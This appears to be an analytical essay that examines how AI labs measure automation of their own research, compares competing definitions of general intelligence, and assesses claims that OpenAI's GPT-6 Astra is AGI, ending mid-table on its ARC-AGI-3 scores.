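Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude was collaborating without leading in roughly another 64%. None of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic got its figures by examining internal records, including Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic's own models then rated the work.

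The word "leads" is stronger than the definition behind it. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same work as "driven by" Claude. At AL4, a person still decides that the task is worth doing, corrects the AI along the way and approves the result. Few people would say that a good doctoral student runs the laboratory when a professor oversees the student's experiment in much the same way.

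The index measures how Anthropic uses Claude, which depends on what Claude can do and on what Anthropic allows. Anthropic expects the figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down. A fall from 26% to 15% might therefore mean only that managers had become more cautious.

According to Anthropic's figures on oversight, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which people saw the 50 or so most serious. People may approve the result of a job that Claude leads, but software approves nearly all the steps. If autonomy is how far a system may act without a person approving each step,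 these agents already have a good deal of it at AL4.

### How much the 26% could be wrong

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The line between AL3 and AL4 is easy to misjudge because a few chat messages may not show whether an engineer gave "close direction" or a "high-level ask". Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

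A modest bias in the rating models would change the result a lot. Suppose they recognise all the work that Claude led, but also credit it with leading 10% of the rest. If the true share is *p*, the measured share is *p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). The measured share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of about 18%.

The February figure, less than 1%, is some evidence against an error of that size. If the models had made the same mistake at the same rate then, the index would have shown at least 10%. This isn't conclusive, because Claude may have been doing mostly AL2 work in February, which is harder to confuse with AL4. The large rise is probably real, but the exact level is less certain.

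The share also depends on the unit. If an AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, and each of those takes one hour while each of the others takes five, it leads 26% of the tasks but under 7% of the hours. Epoch AI splits a task in two if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This rule is sensible, but it makes the number of tasks depend partly on a forecast.

The 26% share of the work is also not enough to determine how much AI speeds up research. If AI did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to supervise it and wait for experiments to finish running.

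### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two deadlines in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. It defines the threshold, an automated research intern, as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

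This definition requires fairly high capability but little autonomy. People choose and define the task and direct the work, which would be about AL3 or AL4 on Epoch AI's scale. The AI researcher OpenAI plans for 2028 is also supposed to work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that target without reaching AL5.

OpenAI's figures show that its staff have handed a great deal of work to agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents' hours count equally whether they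 reach a dead end or find a bug.

Success rates are more direct evidence about the claim. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intern may work under direction, so this doesn't refute the claim. But the definition includes tasks of a few days, and these would take a person at most one working day.

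OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can make a success rate misleading. If agents succeed at 40 tasks and fail at 20, and the outcome of another 40 is unclear, the reported rate is 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. The definition also doesn't specify a required success rate. A system that completes one in ten three-day tasks can do such tasks in one sense, but an employer would not accept that rate from an intern.

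OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company also notes that as AI takes over some tasks, the tasks it can't do take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

### What an outside check would need

Two companies have so far graded themselves, using different methods. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

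Auditors could check Anthropic's 26% figure without a huge effort. If they drew 400 pieces of work at random and found that Claude had led 26% of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. They would have to draw the sample themselves from complete records, including abandoned projects and work that nobody discussed on Slack. Before starting, they should decide what counts as one piece of work. At least two people should rate each piece separately, without seeing Claude's rating, because frequent disagreement between them would show that the levels are too vague. They should also rate work from February by the same rules.

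Outsiders should test OpenAI's claim. They could choose unpublished research tasks that took skilled people two or three days, state in advance what success rate counts as a pass, and record every human intervention.

Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey when it assessed the risks of automated research in February 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is hard to get accurate estimates from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An index that concentrated on AL5 would overlook the same possibility.

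Other measures can avoid judging who led. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of people. Accountants could check this without reading any research. But the share would also rise if a company bought more chips, so it can only support other evidence. The paper also proposes measuring whether people's ability to oversee AI research keeps up with its pace, which is separate from how much of the research AI does.

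Access is the harder problem. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to its internal risk teams', and have them monitor figures such as the index. It has already tried this kind of access with METR. Anthropic let METR see confidential information but kept the right to redact it from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

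METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts could reasonably disagree. Auditors could still publish how often human raters agreed with Claude's ratings, and in which direction they differed, without revealing what the work was about.

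## Competing definitions of general intelligence

Depending on what "general" means, an AI system could lead a quarter of a company's research without being general, or be general without ever having done research. The main definitions use one of four criteria: whether AI can do people's paid work, whether it has the same range of mental abilities as people, how efficiently it learns, or how well it pursues goals in any environment a computer could simulate. A system can meet one of these criteria and fall far short of another.

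### Doing people's work

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter dates from April 2018, according to The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economic value. OpenAI's 2026 principles put less weight on AGI than the charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people who argue about AGI still usually quote the charter.

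The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar criterion in *AI Magazine* in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs it can do acceptably measures progress. Nilsson's standard is lower than OpenAI's, which requires AI to "outperform" people, so an AI bookkeeper exactly as good as a human one would meet only Nilsson's standard for that job.

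The best argument for this kind of definition is that it measures what most people want to know. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from the Substack newsletter amistrongeryet, frames the question as whether AI can "hold down a job". Work is also harder to fake than an exam. An employer will eventually find out if an AI accountant invents invoices, even if it did well on accountancy exams.

The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, wages or tasks. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, sixty clean houses for £20,000 a year, thirty do office work for £40,000 and ten design software for £120,000, so each group earns £1.2 million in total. If an AI system outperforms the office workers and software designers, it outperforms people in 40% of jobs, but those jobs earn 67% of wages. If every job consists of ten tasks and the system is better at nine of them, it outperforms people at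 90% of tasks but cannot take over any job.

Testers could make the criterion fairly precise by drawing tasks at random from a database such as O\*NET, weighting them by wages, and giving each one to the system and to people who do it for a living. Judges would compare the results without knowing which were the system's. The testers would still have to decide whether price matters, because a system that drafts contracts slightly worse than a solicitor, but for a thousandth of her fee, might replace her without outperforming her.

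Morris and colleagues objected that the charter's wording implies deployment, but it need not, since a system could outperform people in a test before anyone deployed it. The words "highly autonomous" are a bigger problem, because they might exclude a system that answered every question better than any consultant but never acted by itself. Testing autonomy can also require deployment, since the only sure way to find out whether AI can run a shop for a year is to let it run one.

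A collection of narrow programs is a hard case for the charter. If engineers built a thousand programs that each did one job without supervision and could do nothing else, together they might outperform people at most valuable work. The collection could then meet the charter's definition, which refers to "systems" in the plural, even though it would be odd to call any of the programs general. Nilsson avoided this problem by asking for a single kind of system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, as they teach a new employee. Adding that condition to the charter would fix its definition but also make it partly about learning.

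The criterion also needs a date, because machines change what people are willing to pay for. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and very few do now. If AI took over bookkeeping, bookkeeping would become cheaper and make up a smaller share of valuable work. Testers could avoid this problem by using the jobs and wages of a fixed year, such as 2018.

### A profile of human abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on human cognition rather than the economy. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by giving people many short tests and seeing which scores correlated. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, usually do well on another but may be only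 average at rotating shapes in their heads, so vocabulary and mental rotation belong to different broad abilities.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a standard version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, with a general factor at the top, sixteen broad abilities below it and more than eighty narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

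| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
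| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Describe a historical event without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond at once to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system gets no extra credit for being superhuman in a domain, so one that scores 0 in any domain can reach at most 90, even if it is better at mathematics than any human has ever been. That is below the threshold, but it sounds close. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

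Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would penalise a score of 0 in any domain more heavily. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so GPT-5's 0 for memory storage would make its total 0. If GPT-5 gained one point for memory storage, that total would jump to about 49, while the simple sum would rise from 57 to 58. Neither change describes a slight improvement in memory very well, which is a good reason to look at the individual domain scores.

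Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory to measure generality, but gives half of the total score to sensorimotor ability. A system without a body could therefore score at most 50% on that measure, but could score 100% on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Taking the list of abilities from an outside theory makes the criterion harder to adjust after the fact. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the definition as anchored because its proponents cannot revise the theory it comes from. This is nearly true, although Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, also worked on the definition. The paper also points out that people applying the theory to machines still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and treat memory.

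The definitions' different treatment of memory could matter most. Suppose an assistant writes notes after every conversation and rereads them the next morning, so it can correctly say what it discussed with someone yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues would be reluctant to give it full marks for memory storage, because they regard long prompts and document searches as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Such workarounds become inefficient and unreliable when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. In Google DeepMind's framework, Burnell and colleagues would test how well the system keeps track of information, regardless of how it does so, and they count built-in tools as part of the system. The same assistant could therefore pass one memory test and fail the other.

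Burnell and colleagues are probably right from the point of view of a buyer, who cares whether the assistant remembers. But the test then has to be long enough to expose the weakness that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, and a single question about the previous day would not do that. A better test would teach the assistant a company's procedures over several weeks, change some of them, and check whether it applied the current ones without a reminder.

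The case of Henry Molaison makes the 100-point threshold look too strict. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still hold a conversation and do well on intelligence tests, and few people would say he lacked general intelligence. Yet he would have lost most of the ten points for storage. His case need not refute the definition, which describes a capable adult rather than the minimum for having a mind. Hendrycks and colleagues add that 100 points represents mastery of every tested skill, which is more than a college degree requires. Many well-educated adults would presumably miss the threshold too.

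Tests designed for humans can also mislead when a machine takes them. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, notes that people designed these tests to tell human beings apart or to judge whether someone is fit for a task. A driving theory test covers road signs and stopping distances but not whether the applicant can recognise a pedestrian, because anyone who can read the questions almost certainly can. A machine may know all the signs and still fail to recognise a pedestrian. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many abilities that are easy for people, and by advising testers to reword questions in case a developer trained its system on them.

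Google DeepMind's framework goes further in this direction. Burnell and colleagues would use private tasks that an independent body has checked. Because AI models can give different answers to the same question, the testers would also report how uncertain each score is. They would give a percentile for each of the ten faculties described earlier, without combining them into a total that could obscure a weak one.

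The two lists also differ in content. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as one of their ten domains, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues give 2 points for understanding other people's beliefs, which Burnell and colleagues place under social cognition, one of their ten faculties. A slow but socially skilled system would therefore look better in Google DeepMind's profile. The competition Burnell and Kelly announced covered five of the ten faculties, so half of that profile still lacked good tests in March 2026.

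Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets the threshold higher. For him, an AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those of the most creative scientists, because the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible. One version of his "Einstein test" is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

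Part of the result would be easy to check. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and a correct theory would have to account for that. But the developers would have to keep every later idea out of the training data. A single success could also be luck, so it would be better to repeat the test with other discoveries and cut-off dates.

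One objection to the Einstein test is that almost no human would pass it. Hassabis can reply that AGI should match what human minds are capable of, not what one person achieves. That reply is consistent, but it sets his threshold well above the abilities of a well-educated adult. The test also covers only invention, so a model could pass it and still fail his broader criterion because it could not do an everyday task such as planning a child's birthday party.

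### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he points out that developers can buy almost any amount of skill at a task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. In simplified form,

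intelligence = (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over the tasks. Priors are what the system has before it starts, including anything its developers built in. Experience is what it meets while learning, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how far the test differs from the practice.

Suppose two programs learn a card game and end up playing equally well, which gives both a numerator of 60 in an invented unit. Both began with the rules, which count as 10 units in the denominator. The first also needed millions of practice games, which count as 110 units, and the second needed a few evenings of practice, which count as 20. The first scores 60/120, or 0.5, and the second scores 60/30, or 2, even though a spectator would see no difference in their play.

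The case for defining general intelligence as the ability to learn is strongest when the future is unlike the past. A system that has superb skills but cannot learn more is little help with a new product or a new disease, and nobody can list such situations in advance. Tests of existing skills, however many, do not show how the system will cope with new situations.

Chollet's full formula uses the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, which nobody can compute in general. He therefore built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that holds priors and experience roughly constant. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling enclosed spaces with yellow. The system has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, counting and geometry,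 so language and schooling give little advantage. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers should not help much.

Developers found they could get around this by searching through huge numbers of candidate rules by brute force, or by training models on large sets of similar puzzles. The second version, in 2025, kept the grids but removed many puzzles vulnerable to brute-force search and added ones that combine several rules. Chollet's team also began publishing the cost of each attempt, because a score alone doesn't measure efficiency.

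ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, discover the goal, and use what it has learned on harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. This comes closer to Chollet's formula, since the number of actions directly measures experience during the test.

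No version of ARC-AGI can measure the experience a model had before the test. If a company trains its model on a million games it made itself, most of the model's practice happens where the testers cannot see it. Keeping the test games hidden makes this training less useful but does not remove the advantage. ARC-AGI also covers a fairly narrow range of puzzles, and a player could do well without remembering any of them the next day. In the scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues, the reasoning that ARC-AGI tests falls within a single domain, where inferring rules is worth 4 points out of 100.

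As a practical threshold, Chollet has suggested that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Failure to find such tasks would be convincing if many people had tried hard for a long time, but no single test result could show that the threshold had been met.

Suppose a system had absorbed a thousand lifetimes of practice and could do every job that exists today, but learned anything new more slowly than a ten-year-old. Chollet's measure would rate it below the child, though most employers would still hire it. Chollet could reply that the system is skilled rather than intelligent, and that the difference will show when the jobs change. This is a good reply, but it uses the word "intelligent" more narrowly than most people do. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts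 that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

### A universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. They surveyed some seventy definitions and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned this into a formula:

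Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
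- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased towards heads, a good agent notices this after a while and switches to two. Nobody explains the rules to the agent, so it has to learn all this from its rewards.

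The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 normally expects 10 next. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that is the wrong answer on an IQ test.

A calculation with two environments shows how the formula works. Suppose a matching game has a complexity of 2 bits and a war game has 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A specialist program earns 0.1 in the matching game and 1 in the war game, while a generalist earns 0.8 and 0.5.

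| Agent | Matching game | War game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025 | 1 × 1/32 = 0.031 | 0.056 |
| Generalist | 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.200 | 0.5 × 1/32 = 0.016 | 0.216 |

The generalist scores almost four times as high, although it is much worse at the harder game. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter conclude that the chess computer Deep Blue would have very low universal intelligence, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

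The main obstacle to computing the real sum is finding K for each environment, rather than the infinite number of terms. To find K, someone has to prove that no program shorter than the one they have found describes the environment. They could run every shorter program and check its output, but some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones will. People can therefore find short descriptions of an environment, but cannot always prove that they have found the shortest.

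In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical substitute for the measure. They generated random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs come up more often in a random sample, so simple environments get more weight without the need to calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K). They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and about 90% of programs stayed within this limit.

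The formula is attractive because it gives a single scale from an agent that acts at random to AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible use of its experience and has the highest possible score. It favours no species or culture and does not go out of date when the job market changes. It also ignores how an agent works, so Legg and Hutter would call a huge table of stored answers intelligent if it did well in enough environments. They leave computing resources out of the definition, arguing that people would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet would count the stored answers as priors and give the table a very low score.

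The most serious objection is that the scores depend on the choice of programming language, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Suppose a language had the war game built in as a single command, so that the war game had a complexity of 2 bits and the matching game had 5. The specialist would then score 0.253 and the generalist 0.150, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

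Legg and Hutter recognised this and hoped that a simple language would keep the effect small, at least for highly intelligent agents. Changing the language alters every K by at most a fixed number of bits. This may matter little for complexity itself, but 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that a bad enough choice of language can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that requiring a "natural" language doesn't solve the problem, because one could define "natural" only by comparison with some other language, which someone would also have to choose.

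Legg and Veness sensibly chose a very simple language and tested how useful the results were. This can produce a decent test, but not a neutral one. Critics can also ask why simple environments should count for so much. Hospitals are complex, and a system's skill at the matching game would matter little to a patient. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

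The formula also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and suspected that the score might not be very high compared with some learning programs, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. Someone could choose a value of Υ and call every system above it general, but there would be no particular reason to think that humans would score above it.

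### What each definition counts

None of these definitions sets a maximum failure rate, a serious omission for anyone who wants to leave a system unattended. In Legg and Hutter's formula, for instance, rewards never fall below 0, so an agent that wipes a hospital's records loses at most the reward it would otherwise have earned. The table compares how the definitions treat reliability and four other matters.

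| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Physical work | Reliability | Learning after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work (OpenAI, Nilsson) | Most paid work, or a share of jobs | People who do the work | Not excluded | Counts as part of doing the work well | Required by Nilsson; otherwise only if the work needs it |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten domains | A well-educated adult | Excluded | 4 points for not inventing facts | 10 points for long-term storage |
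| Burnell and colleagues | Ten faculties | Adults with an upper secondary education | Includes motor control | Repeated tests, with uncertainty stated | Tested under learning and memory |
| Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI | New tasks; in ARC-AGI, puzzles and games | People with similar basic knowledge | Not in ARC-AGI | Exact answers in the grid puzzles | Central, but ARC-AGI does not test long-term retention |
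| Legg and Hutter's formula | Every environment a computer could simulate | None | Only if a computer can simulate it | Average reward, which can hide rare disasters | Counts if it increases reward |

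## One AI system judged by several definitions

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Within three days, OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era", and the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Astra meets some of the definitions in use and probably fails others, and there isn't enough evidence to judge it against several more.

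### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would recognise that AGI had arrived. He now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

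This is a forecast of how people will use a word, and a survey could test it. It provides little information about what Astra can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", credited Astra and promised 400,000 more chips. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

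Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* also quotes his reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". This second objection is stronger, because a chip seller can be right about what people build with the chips, but nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it false. Even so, Marcus's first impression of the model itself, Astra, was that it looked "pretty impressive" and that several reports suggested a genuine advance, as quoted in a forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

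Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, under a criterion that few researchers accept. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI,'* Kahn (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman suggested this was five to twenty years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that the company did not have to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

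Fridman's criterion doesn't limit the number of attempts. If 100,000 agents each started a company, and one company was briefly worth $1 billion while the other 99,999 failed, that one success would meet his criterion for AGI. On an earnings call in August, Huang dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and added that AI had already reached it for certain tasks, according to TechSpot (2026). Most researchers would call a system narrow if it is general only for certain tasks.

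### Astra against the definitions

The AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the abilities these tests measure. The Society's evidence on Turing's imitation game, for instance, comes from earlier GPT models. In an experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and they mistook the model for the human more than half the time.

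The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how AI compares with people at economically valuable work. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports many results on office tasks. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, while the best rival listed scored 31.4%. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives credit for partly finished tasks. But OpenAI's tables compare Astra only with other AI models. A score of 41.4% would be superhuman if skilled workers scored 30%, but poor if they scored 95%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI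 Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work is missing.

Even among AI models, Astra did not lead on every measure. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI listed it at 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If high scores across many benchmarks were enough to make Astra an AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would qualify at least as well. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI claims based on such scores confuse success on benchmarks with flexibility in the real world.

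Astra has also helped make discoveries. Mathematicians had recently shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped OpenAI lower that figure to 186. The result is original, but it improves a bound within an existing theory, whereas Demis Hassabis asks for invention on the scale of general relativity.

Astra easily meets the standard of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who already considered the best language models of 2023 to be AGI. Musser quotes him as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language", so in his view AGI did not arrive in September. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than people read. Astra fails that standard however well it performs. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

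| Definition or test | Evidence | Verdict | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | People often took GPT-4.5 for a human | Probably passes | A test of Astra itself, with longer conversations |
| Agüera y Arcas: an open-ended range of tasks | Results in mathematics, programming, law and office work | Met, as by earlier models | Nothing |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Not shown | A blind comparison with people who do the work |
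| *Levels of AGI*, Competent level | 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems; strong programming and computer use | Emerging on a strict reading, arguably Competent | Percentiles against skilled adults, especially for long projects |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Large gains in reasoning since GPT-5, which scored 57 | Probably not met | Scores in all ten domains, above all for long-term memory storage |
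| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Strong reasoning and problem solving | Not shown | A comparison with a sample of adults on every faculty |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Met within the games | A measure of practice before the test; less restricted tasks |
| Hassabis's full range of human abilities | A better bound on gaps between primes | Not met | A discovery like relativity, and everyday abilities too |
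| Legg and Hutter's formula | None | No verdict possible | A computable score and a threshold |

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That standard is close to Chollet's practical threshold, but Walsh was making a prediction, not reporting a result. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't believe Astra is an AGI. Her reason is that there is no stable definition to judge it by, which seems a better reason to withhold judgement than to answer no.

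### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's best-known result is its score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores on the same hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from what the model can remember between moves.

A model playing one of these games receives the state of the board, reasons about it, chooses an action and then receives the new state. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests. When the record gets too long, the harness compresses it, which engineers call compaction.

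OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction.

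The effect on Astra was larger, and it depended on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
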